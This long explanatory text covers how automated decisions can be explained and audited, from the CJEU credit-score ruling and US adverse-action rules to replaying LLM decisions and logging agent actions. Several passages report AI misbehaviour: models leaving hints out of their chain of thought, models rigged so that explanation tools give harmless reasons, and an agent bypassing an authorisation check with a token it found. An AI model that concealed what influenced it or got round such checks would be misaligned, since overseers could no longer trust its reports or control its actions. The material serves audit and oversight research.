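1. The data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK the information. D&B challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her.
2. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. The company had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how the score came about.
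3. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce that ruling, refused to do so. It considered D&B's answer sufficient, although D&B had added nothing since the ruling.
4. CK took the council to the Vienna Administrative Court, which now had to specify what D&B should hand over. It appointed an expert, and in 2022 it referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice.

The expert wanted D&B to give CK her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, D&B would also have had to give her at least 25 comparable profiles from the same period, with names, which would have revealed other people's finances to her. An engineer would probably ask for much the same information, because it would allow someone to recalculate the score.

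### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and let her see which of her personal data D&B used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse D&B from explaining it.

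The Court reasoned that the explanation should help CK exercise her right to contest the decision, which she can't do well without understanding the reasons for it. A page of coefficients wouldn't help most people object. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual statement can be short even when the model is complex.

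The expert's concern was still reasonable, because a simple explanation can be false and CK couldn't have detected this without seeing the calculation. Under the Court's ruling, she can check her own data through the general right of access, which also covers the profile that D&B sent to the operator. D&B also has to explain any difference between that profile and the result it gave her. But the ruling does not give her the means to recalculate the score herself.

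Somebody else may have to do that, and the Court's ruling on trade secrets makes it possible. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The judgment leaves open whether the company must do this whenever it withholds something or only after a complaint. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services firms about it.

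### A score with three inputs

Suppose a self-employed builder asks the wholesaler to raise his credit limit, and software decides by itself:

```
score = 500
        + 10 × years as a customer
        - 60 × late payments in the past 12 months
        -  2 × percentage of the current limit in use

450 or more: approve      below 450: refuse
```

The builder has been a customer for three years, has paid late twice and is using 40% of his limit. His score is 500 + 30 − 120 − 80 = 330, so the software refuses. To find out what would have changed the result, the wholesaler runs the same calculation with different inputs:

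| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | Refused |
| One late payment instead of two | 390 | Refused |
| None of the limit in use | 410 | Refused |
| No late payments | 450 | Approved |
| One late payment and 10% of the limit in use | 450 | Approved |
| 15 years as a customer | 450 | Approved |

All three approvals are correct counterfactuals, but the builder can do nothing about the last one except wait twelve years. The letter could read:

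> We refused the increase mainly because you paid invoices 881 and 940 late and were using 40% of your limit. We would have approved it if you had made no late payments, or if you had made one and were using 10% of your limit. We also counted your three years as a customer in your favour.

The builder can use this letter to ask for a correction if invoice 940 belongs to another builder with the same name. He can also see that the correction alone would leave him at 390, so he should pay down his balance as well before applying again.

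The wholesaler can write the letter only if it kept a decision record like this one:

```
decision       7731, increase refused, 4 May, 10:42
customer       2208
score version  3.2 (formula and cut-off stored under this number)
inputs         years as customer   3     customer file
               late payments       2     invoices 881, 940
               limit in use        40%   ledger, 4 May, 10:41
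result         330, cut-off 450
sent to        credit desk, 4 May, 10:42
decided by     software, under a rule the finance manager approved
told customer  letter 7731-A, 5 May
```

The version matters because the wholesaler may change the weights in June. If it then used the new formula to answer the builder, it would describe a calculation that didn't produce the builder's decision. The last line lets an investigator check whether what the wholesaler told the builder matches what it did, since D&B's answer seems to have failed in that respect.

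To reduce that risk, the code that makes the decision should also produce the figures in the letter. A separate explanation program can diverge from the real one without anyone noticing. A reviewer can test this before release by taking ten refusals, making the changes each letter describes, and checking that the live system approves all ten. The reviewer should also show a letter to somebody who doesn't know the system and ask which data affected the decision.

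A counterfactual doesn't justify the rule. The builder still won't know why a late payment costs 60 points, or whether it should.

### What a US lender has to say

The US duty is older and requires reasons instead of counterfactuals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses a consumer, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty covers refusals by people as well as by software.

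The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of picking the reasons. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant, factor by factor, with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants average 470 points on the wholesaler's score:

| Factor | Points, average of those who just passed | Points, the builder | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years as a customer | +60 | +30 | 30 |
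| Late payments | −30 | −120 | 90 |
| Limit in use | −60 | −80 | 20 |

The principal reasons would be late payments and then the length of time as a customer. Use of the limit comes last, although it is the factor the builder could change most quickly. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against him, so a notice could just list "length of time as a customer". A US notice might therefore help the builder spot an error but not plan his next application.

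The lender must give reasons but doesn't have to disclose weights, so it can comply without revealing its formula. It still has to know the real reasons, which must relate to the factors it scored. If it can't extract them from its model, it has a design problem that it should have found before using the model.

### Choosing between a simple model and an explained one

The wholesaler's score comes from an interpretable model, meaning a person can follow the whole calculation. A lender could instead train a model that has hundreds of inputs and is too complex for anyone to follow, then fit a second program to explain its results. Engineers call this post-hoc explanation.

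In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against explaining opaque models after the fact. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model, while one that didn't would be wrong about some people, and the lender might not know which. She also disputed the assumption that opaque models are more accurate. When the data consists of meaningful columns, such as payment histories, a carefully built simple model often does about as well. One of her examples, a short set of rules based on age, sex and criminal history, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

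Post-hoc methods can also disagree with one another. Suppose an opaque model deducts 100 points only when a customer has both late payments and a high balance, and the builder has both. Here are three reasonable ways to divide the blame:

| Method | Late payments | High balance |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the builder and remove one factor | 100 | 100 |
| Start from a customer with neither and add one factor | 0 | 0 |
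| Average over both orders of adding them (the Shapley value) | 50 | 50 |

The arithmetic is correct in every column, but each method measures something different, so a letter that reports only one column hides the choice of method. In 2022, Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six popular methods and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way to resolve these conflicts. In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built deliberately discriminatory models for which two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, gave harmless reasons. A lender could use the same technique to mislead a regulator.

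There are good replies to Rudin. Simple models rarely perform as well as complex ones on photographs, speech or free text. Even with tables of data, a small gain in accuracy can matter. On 100,000 loans, cutting the default rate by half a percentage point prevents 500 defaults. Interpretable models also take skilled people time to build, as Rudin acknowledges, and rivals can copy them easily.

The Court's judgment does not require an interpretable model either. Anyone who can run an opaque model can change one input and see whether the result changes, and the answer will be exact for that model. It is harder to find two or three useful changes among hundreds of inputs, many of which are correlated. If the opaque system is a language model, the lender can't substitute the model's stated reasons for this testing.

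For a credit decision based on a few columns of data, the wholesaler should start with the simple model. It could switch to an opaque model if that model proved clearly better on the wholesaler's own past customers, by enough to justify the extra checking.

### Records of everything around the model

Even a perfect explanation of CK's score would not have shown her why the operator demanded good credit for a €10 contract, or whether anyone there could overrule the score. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that explanations of models often miss what matters because they leave out these parts of the process. They propose designing the whole process, from the decision to buy a system to the investigation of a complaint, so that others can review it.

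The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. Judges usually ask whether an official followed a proper process, such as considering all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones, rather than whether they themselves would have decided the same way. The law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but courts can review life-and-death decisions without one. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the practice of examining each step of the process, but don't want to impose public-sector standards on companies.

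Their framework has four stages. Applied to the builder's refusal, it might call for these records:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why the wholesaler automated the decision, who approved it, what risks they considered, and what access to records the supplier promised |
| Model building | Where the payment data came from, which inputs the team rejected, the test results, and who chose 450 |
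| Decision-making | The decision record, what the credit desk saw and changed, and what followed from the refusal |
| Investigation | Complaints, audits, corrections, and what the wholesaler disclosed to whom |

The framework calls for a record of what people actually did, because daily practice often departs from the written procedure. Suppose the wholesaler's manual states that a clerk reviews every refusal, but according to the log, one clerk confirmed 40 refusals in ten minutes. The wholesaler can hardly call these careful human checks when they took an average of 15 seconds each.

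Many such records are missing because nobody thought to keep them, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". They also warn against recording everything, which can overwhelm the investigator and expose the people whose data the records contain. They want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will read them.

This framework is untested, and the paper doesn't measure whether reviewable systems lead to fairer decisions. The framework lets each organisation decide which records to keep, so an organisation with something to hide could choose badly. The paper acknowledges that records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them.

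### The Dutch officials who did not know why

CK couldn't understand the decision about her, and in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal even the officials who checked flagged cases lacked an explanation. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications by their risk of being wrong or fraudulent, and an official manually checked the riskiest. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

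One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using it in this way was discriminatory. If officials had seen that an applicant's nationality raised the score, they could have discounted it or complained. Without that information, the manual check offered little protection against the model's bias, and officials couldn't give parents a reason because they didn't have one.

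The model caused only part of the scandal, which led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. The tax authority often demanded a full year's benefit back over small errors, and its fraud teams targeted many families without using the model. A list of reasons on the official's screen would not have changed either practice, but it might have exposed the use of nationality years earlier.

To check for this fault, a reviewer can show the people who will handle flagged cases a case that the model has flagged wrongly, on the screen they will use, and ask them to argue against the flag. If the screen shows only a score, they will have nothing to base an argument on.

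### What the EU's AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including judging people's creditworthiness. Annex I lists product laws, and AI safety components of products covered by those laws can also count as high-risk. A provider develops such a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text. Cooley reports that the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026.

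| Article | Duty | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log events automatically throughout its life | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | People can understand, override and stop the system | Provider, with measures for the deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
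| 26 | Appoint competent overseers, and keep logs for at least six months | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | August 2026, with doubts |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the later dates. The duties in the first four rows apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Systems on the market by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

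On a plain reading, Article 86 is already in force but may have almost nothing to apply to for another year. The annotated text *Article 86* gives its original date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus doesn't appear to change it. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk now apply only from December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems seems to cover the whole Act.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* could matter a good deal later. It covers decisions a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a system, so having a person sign off at the end doesn't remove the duty to explain. The phone operator would have to explain its own decision, not only D&B's score. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

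For credit scoring, Article 12 requires only that logs serve general purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must include the matching input and identify the people who verified the result. The wholesaler might therefore comply with a log that omitted the builder's late payments, and then be unable to write his letter.

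Six months is also short, given that more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice. Regulation B requires US lenders to keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, which wouldn't have been long enough either. A fixed minimum retention period therefore must be combined with a legal hold that starts as soon as somebody complains.

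Article 14 deals more directly with the Dutch problem. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. An official who sees only a risk score probably can't do either.

### Keeping the record and deleting the person

Almost everything that helps the builder contest his refusal is also personal data about him. The GDPR requires organisations to keep such data no longer than they need it, and often lets people have it erased. Exceptions cover data that an organisation must keep by law or that somebody needs for a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month period does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Neither law sets how many years the wholesaler should keep decision 7731.

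The wholesaler can reduce the conflict by storing the parts of the record separately. The formula, the cut-off and the test results needn't identify anybody, and a provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation for ten years anyway. The wholesaler can delete the builder's inputs and his letter sooner, once the builder can no longer bring a claim. Until then, few people should be able to open them, and the system should log each time somebody does.

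Deletion can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. If the builder asks the wholesaler to erase everything and challenges the refusal a month later, nobody will be able to explain the decision. The GDPR has an alternative called restriction, in which an organisation keeps the data a person needs for a claim but otherwise stops using it. The wholesaler's deletion form should offer this option and explain the difference.

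A tamper-evident log makes erasure harder because removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The wholesaler can keep the builder's data outside the chain and put only a hash of it inside, so that deleting the data leaves the chain intact. But a hash of a few simple facts is easy to reverse. With 0 to 50 years as a customer, 0 to 20 late payments and 0 to 100% of the limit in use, there are only 108,171 combinations, which a laptop could try almost instantly. The wholesaler should add a long random number to the data before hashing it, store that number with the data, and delete both together. Its lawyers should decide whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data.

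Before release, a reviewer can send the system a deletion request and a complaint about the same invented customer on the same day. If the system erases the inputs before anyone has read the complaint, the team needs to change the order in which the system handles the two.

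## Re-running an AI decision: tests of replay, stated reasoning and fault tracing

The wholesaler can recalculate the builder's credit score because the score has three inputs and a formula. It has no formula for the purchasing assistant's decision to order 4,000 bags of cement when the warehouse needed 400. With a complete log of that order, including every message, tool call and setting, the manager could run the decision again, read the reasons the model gave at the time, or ask another model to find the step that went wrong. Researchers have tested all three methods, and each establishes less than the manager would probably hope.

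### One prompt, 1,000 runs, 80 answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so a difference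 in one token can change many later ones.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions and large numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Here is the effect on a machine that keeps three significant digits:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4     1004 rounds to 1000, then 1004 rounds to 1000 again
                   total: 1000

1000 + (4 + 4)     4 + 4 = 8, then 1008 rounds to 1010
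                   total: 1010
```

Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up so many numbers for each token that small differences still appear. The order of the additions depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. A busy server forms larger batches, and the chip then splits the sums differently. The number of other customers' requests can therefore change the answer, although their content doesn't. The wholesaler's log can't include that number unless the supplier provides it.

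The difference is usually too small to matter, except when two tokens have almost the same score. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and a rival token overtook it. The server was handling only one request at the time, and the cause was a software component that was switched on by default, so batching isn't the only cause. The paper also reports a study of 188 requests in which a model had to call a software function. In two of them, about 1%, the model made a different call when only the batch changed. That is a low rate for a chatbot, but an assistant that places 50,000 orders a year might place a few hundred of them differently than it would have at a quieter time of day.

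### What a repeatable answer costs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the low-level programs that do the arithmetic so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best version of the fix, about 62% longer.

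Other groups have since reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program that companies use to run models on their own servers. Users can also set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so an answer can be repeatable even above temperature zero. LMSYS recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is still much slower than normal operation.

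Qi and colleagues' method took only 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching. They kept the size and layout of the batch constant without changing the arithmetic, so a protected request always occupies the same space whatever runs beside it. The guarantee holds only while the hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch size all stay the same, whereas Thinking Machines Lab's method allows the batch size to change. Both methods can fail to reproduce an old answer after a server upgrade, so a company that wants exact replay also has to record the hardware and software and keep them available.

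Companies that run their own models can use these options. A company that rents a model can only ask whether its supplier offers anything similar.

If an exact replay of the stored inputs produces the stored output again, the record probably has everything that affected the decision. But the manager still won't know why the assistant ordered 4,000 bags. Exact replay can also make a decision look more certain than it was. If the tokens for 4,000 and 400 had almost equal probabilities, a repeatable system would return 4,000 every time, although slightly different rounding would have produced the right order.

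To find the cause, the manager has to change something and see what happens. Ordinary, unrepeatable software is good enough for this if the manager runs the decision many times. Suppose the assistant read an out-of-date stock figure and a supplier's email before it placed the order:

| What the manager changes | Runs | Orders for 4,000 bags |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 91 |
| Corrects the stock figure | 100 | 88 |
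| Removes one line from the supplier's email | 100 | 3 |

In this invented example, the line in the email almost certainly mattered and the stock figure probably didn't. The first row is important because it shows how often the original inputs lead to the mistake. If the assistant had ordered 4,000 bags in only two of the 100 unchanged runs, the mistake would be rare, and 100 runs of each version would be too few to explain it.

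During these runs, the software should answer the assistant's tool calls from the log, because the live stock figure will have changed since the order and a live ordering tool would buy more cement.

### When there is no model left to run

None of this works after the supplier retires the model. Companies that host models withdraw old versions to free up hardware for new ones, and a customer without the weights can't run the old version. Testing the replacement doesn't help much. If the new model orders 400 bags from the same inputs, the manager learns that it handles them correctly, but not why the old one didn't.

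Disputes can easily last longer than models. CK's case took more than five years, and few hosted models are likely to remain available that long. A complete log would survive, but without the model the company could no longer test any explanation based on it.

The wholesaler could avoid the problem by using an open-weight model, which it can download and keep. It would then have to run the model itself, which would be expensive. It could also ask the supplier for a contract that keeps the old version available for investigations. If neither is practical, the wholesaler should run its tests as soon as somebody complains and save the results with the decision record. Before release, a reviewer can check whether this last option is realistic by comparing the supplier's retirement notice period with the time customers have to complain.

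### Whether models report what influenced them

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like an explanation of the answer. It is faithful if it includes what actually affected the answer.

Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

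The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account isn't necessarily more complete. In some cases the model justified the hinted answer with arguments from the subject matter, which would look convincing to someone who didn't know about the hint.

The line in the supplier's email, say "most yards your size take 4,000", could work in the same way. If the assistant followed it but wrote that demand for cement rises in June, the manager might spend a week checking the sales forecast. A mention of the email in the chain of thought is a good reason to test the email, but the email may have influenced the decision even if it isn't mentioned.

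Both models are old, so their rates shouldn't be applied to a current one. The hints were also so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints that were harder to exploit. When a model needed several steps to get the answer from a hint, its chain of thought nearly always showed them. The manager can therefore rely more on a written conversion from pallets to bags than on the absence of any mention of a number the model saw in an email.

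Some suppliers return only a summary of the chain of thought, partly because rivals could use the full text to train their own models. The customer then can't tell whether the model didn't mention the email or the summary left it out. For example, if a model mentions a hint in 25 out of 100 cases and the summary drops one mention in five, the customer sees 20 mentions and can't tell which five of the other 80 cases originally had one. The customer also can't search the original text for a phrase from the email or run its own program on it to look for warning signs. A decision record should therefore state whether it holds the original chain of thought or a summary.

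A reviewer can repeat the hint experiment on the wholesaler's assistant by putting a misleading line in a test email, finding the orders that change because of it, and counting how many of their explanations mention the line. That count is more useful to the wholesaler than a published rate for a different model.

### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Some decisions come out of long runs in which several agents pass work to one another. The log can be hundreds of pages long, so reviewers may want to give it to a language model and ask what went wrong.

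*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested fault tracing on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs. The runs came from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer questions by browsing the web, reading files and writing code. For each run, three experts agreed on the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling was hard for people too. It took the experts about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

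The researchers then asked GPT-4o to name the agent and the step. They gave it the whole log at once, or one step at a time until it found a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are the averages across both kinds of system in the collection, with and without telling the model the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
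|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The method that was best at finding the agent at fault did worse than guessing at finding the decisive step. The best method for finding the step beat guessing by less than three percentage points. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, didn't do consistently better.

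The answers were more useful when combined across runs. Across the runs from one carefully built system, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. When given the whole log, GPT-4o also came within five steps of the correct step in 43% of those runs. A team could reasonably use such a tool to decide which agent to improve first or where to start reading a log, but on this evidence it would be unfair to blame a particular agent or the person who configured it.

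Later systems are more accurate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the best published step accuracy as 28% on the carefully built system and 52% on the algorithm-generated systems. Both figures are more than double those of simple rules that don't use the log. Always naming the last step is right 12% of the time on the first group, and always naming the first step is right 16% of the time on the second. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the task as nearly saturated for single-agent runs in a newer collection, Who&When Pro, and tests its own system only on multi-agent runs. The wholesaler's assistant is a single agent, so its manager might get more help from these tools than the original study suggests.

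### Whether there is one faulty step to find

Some of the experts' labels may be wrong, which would make high scores less meaningful. Wang and colleagues used a language model to reread 88 of the Who&When runs and concluded that in 37 of them the fault entered before the step the experts marked. Often the plan already contained the wrong assumption, and the marked step only acted on it. No person checked a sample of the model's results, so the figure is tentative.

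The other finding is firmer because it rests on a simple text search that anyone can repeat. In 26 of the 58 runs from the carefully built system, the model supplier's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent and stopped the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the experts had blamed an agent other than the coordinator. Real mistakes may have occurred earlier in those runs, but an investigator who looked only at the agents would have missed the crash. The log therefore has to include errors from the supplier and from the ordinary software around the model.

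Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that handled customer service requests for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. They replayed each failed run to find the earliest database change that made the right result impossible. Of 596 failures, 66 (11.1%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the label for the decisive step marked the point where it stopped. A rule that always picked the last step, without reading the run, therefore matched the label up to 96% of the time on some sets of runs.

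The cement order is the easier kind of failure to trace, because the assistant did something harmful at a particular moment. If it had bought no cement and the warehouse had run out, every step would have been a missed chance to order, and there might be no useful answer to which step caused the shortage. The manager would do better to ask what should have prompted an order.

Someone also has to notice a failure before anyone can trace it. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to judge whether their agents had succeeded, and its ratings separated successful runs from failed ones no better than chance. Success depended on the final contents of the database, but successful and failed conversations could end with the same polite message. For the wholesaler, comparing the day's orders with the stock records would be a better check than asking a model to read the conversations.

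Careful people can still learn a lot from good records. In August 2026, METR used records to reconstruct how a large group of OpenAI's agents had behaved during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In the runs that Wang and colleagues reread, 72% of the logs contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it.

### Two proposals for what an agent should record

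Researchers, companies and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026 and produced a consensus report on AI safety, with a companion volume on managing agents. The volume calls for auditability, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent did, both during a run and afterwards. It recommends that developers log the agent's inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. It also recommends recording the agent's reasoning, including how it divided up the goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

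Most of that list would help the manager. A log of inputs and tool calls shows what the assistant read and did, and lets the manager rerun the decision while the model is available. The volume also recommends protecting logs against tampering and giving users a simpler list of the agent's actions. When several agents work together, the volume makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping their records consistent. This is sensible because the supplier of a single agent can't see the others.

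The log entry on how retrieved information influenced a decision is the weak part, because a program can't copy that influence from the system as it can copy a tool call. If developers fill the entry with the model's own account, they will have the same problem the researchers had with their hints, and a reader may mistake the account for a measurement. Repeated runs with the information removed would be better evidence. The volume supports its advice on auditability with regulations and company practices, but not with an experiment in which investigators used such logs to explain a failure.

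Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes a narrower record, which covers only whether the system should have allowed an action. Faramesh is a program that sits between an agent and its tools:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. Faramesh rewrites the proposal in a standard form, so that two proposals that differ only in spacing or in the order of their parts become identical.
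3. It checks the action against a numbered version of the company's rules and the current state of the system.
4. It allows the action, refuses it or holds it for a person to approve, and adds the result to a tamper-evident log.
5. The tool acts only if it receives a signed permit for that exact action.

An investigator can later replay step 3. Given the same action, rules and state, Faramesh always gives the same result, because ordinary code, not a language model, makes the decision. Replay therefore still works after the supplier has retired the model. The company can also replay old actions under different rules. In Fatmi's example, Faramesh held an email for approval under the original rules and refused it under stricter ones. The wholesaler could replay last year's orders to find out how many a lower spending limit would have stopped.

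Fatmi deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. For the cement, Faramesh could show that the order went through because it was below the spending limit at which a clerk has to approve it, but not why the assistant ordered 4,000 bags. That still answers half of the manager's question, which is who or what authorised the order. This half may be more useful for preventing a repeat, because the wholesaler can lower the limit the same afternoon but might never find out exactly why the model chose that number.

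The evidence for Faramesh comes from its developer, who tested it on one desktop-class computer with simulated tools. It gave the same result in all 10,000 repetitions of one test and typically took about two milliseconds to decide. The paper measured coverage of 99.93% in normal operation, which implies that about seven attempts in 10,000 ran without a valid permit, although Fatmi calls the check impossible to bypass. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test. A real agent could also find another way around the check. PocketOS's agent sent its command straight to Railway with a token it had found, and Railway's servers would not have checked for a Faramesh permit.

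The example record also has a practical gap, because it stores the system's state only as a hash. The hash can prove that a saved copy of the state is the right one, but the decision can't be replayed unless someone saved that copy.

### A record for the cement order

The wholesaler could combine the two approaches. This record separates what the manager can check from what the model merely reported:

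```
order         5201, 4,000 bags of cement, 12 June, 09:14
model         supplier's dated version, retires 31 March
settings      temperature 0, prompt version 14
model read    clerk's request, full text
              stock figure: 35 bags, last updated 11 June
              supplier's email of 10 June, full text
model wrote   order(cement, 4000)
reasoning     supplier's summary, not the original
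errors        none from the model supplier or the tools
allowed by    spending rule 6: no approval below £25,000
state         saved copy of the budget and stock at 09:14
result        accepted, can be cancelled until 13 June, 12:00
```

The manager can repeat the decision until 31 March using the lines from "model" to "model wrote", and can repeat the authorisation using the lines "allowed by" and "state" for as long as the wholesaler keeps them. The record includes the "errors" line because of the content filter that the experts overlooked. It omits the cause because the wholesaler won't know it until somebody runs the tests.

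The full text of emails and requests needs the same limits on access and retention as the builder's credit record. The wholesaler could keep complete records for orders above a set value and shorter ones for the rest. That would save storage and expose less personal data, but a series of mistakes on small orders would be harder to explain than one mistake on a large order.

Before release, a reviewer can plant a fault to test whether the record is good enough to trace it. The reviewer adds a misleading line to one supplier's email in a test copy of the system and lets the assistant place a week of orders. A colleague who doesn't know about the line gets the record of one bad order and has a day to work out who or what authorised it and what made the assistant choose the quantity. If the colleague can only quote the model's summary, either the record is missing something or the team can't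 re-run the decision. The reviewer should find out which before the model's supplier sets a date for retiring it.

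## A scenario-based review (ATAM) worked through on a refund agent

The cases so far suggest dozens of tests that a reviewer could run before release, and few teams have time for all of them. The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) helps a team choose which to run. People with a stake in the system describe specific events it must handle, rank them, and check how the design would handle the most important ones. The method comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Kazman, Klein and colleagues (1998) set it out in *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method*.

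### How an ATAM review works

In *Evaluating an Architecture*, Bass, Clements and Kazman describe three groups of participants. The evaluation team is three to five people from outside the project. The project's decision makers include the architect and someone who can order changes. The stakeholders are people whose work depends on the design, such as developers, testers, maintenance staff and users. A large system may need 12 to 15 stakeholders.

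The review has nine steps:

1. The leader of the evaluation team explains the method.
2. The project manager or the customer presents the business goals.
3. The architect presents the architecture.
4. The evaluation team lists the main design approaches in it.
5. The team and the decision makers build a utility tree, which breaks each quality they want into specific scenarios and ranks them.
6. The team takes the highest-ranked scenarios one at a time. The architect explains how the design handles each, and the team records what it finds.
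7. The stakeholders propose scenarios of their own and vote on them.
8. The team analyses the winners, perhaps five to ten, in the same way.
9. The team groups the risks into themes and presents them, along with the business goals that each theme threatens.

The first six steps take a day or two. After a break of two or three weeks, the stakeholders join for the last three steps, which take two more days. Their scenarios are a check on the utility tree and usually include important ones that it left out. A large difference between the two suggests that the architect and the stakeholders disagree about what the system is for.

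The team records four kinds of finding. A risk is a design decision that may harm a quality the owners want, and a non-risk is one the team has analysed and considers safe. A sensitivity point is a decision that strongly affects one quality. A trade-off point affects several qualities, improving one while worsening another. For example, components often send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that they are still working. The interval between signals is a sensitivity point because it determines how soon the system detects a failure. It is also a trade-off point because more frequent signals use more processing time and network capacity.

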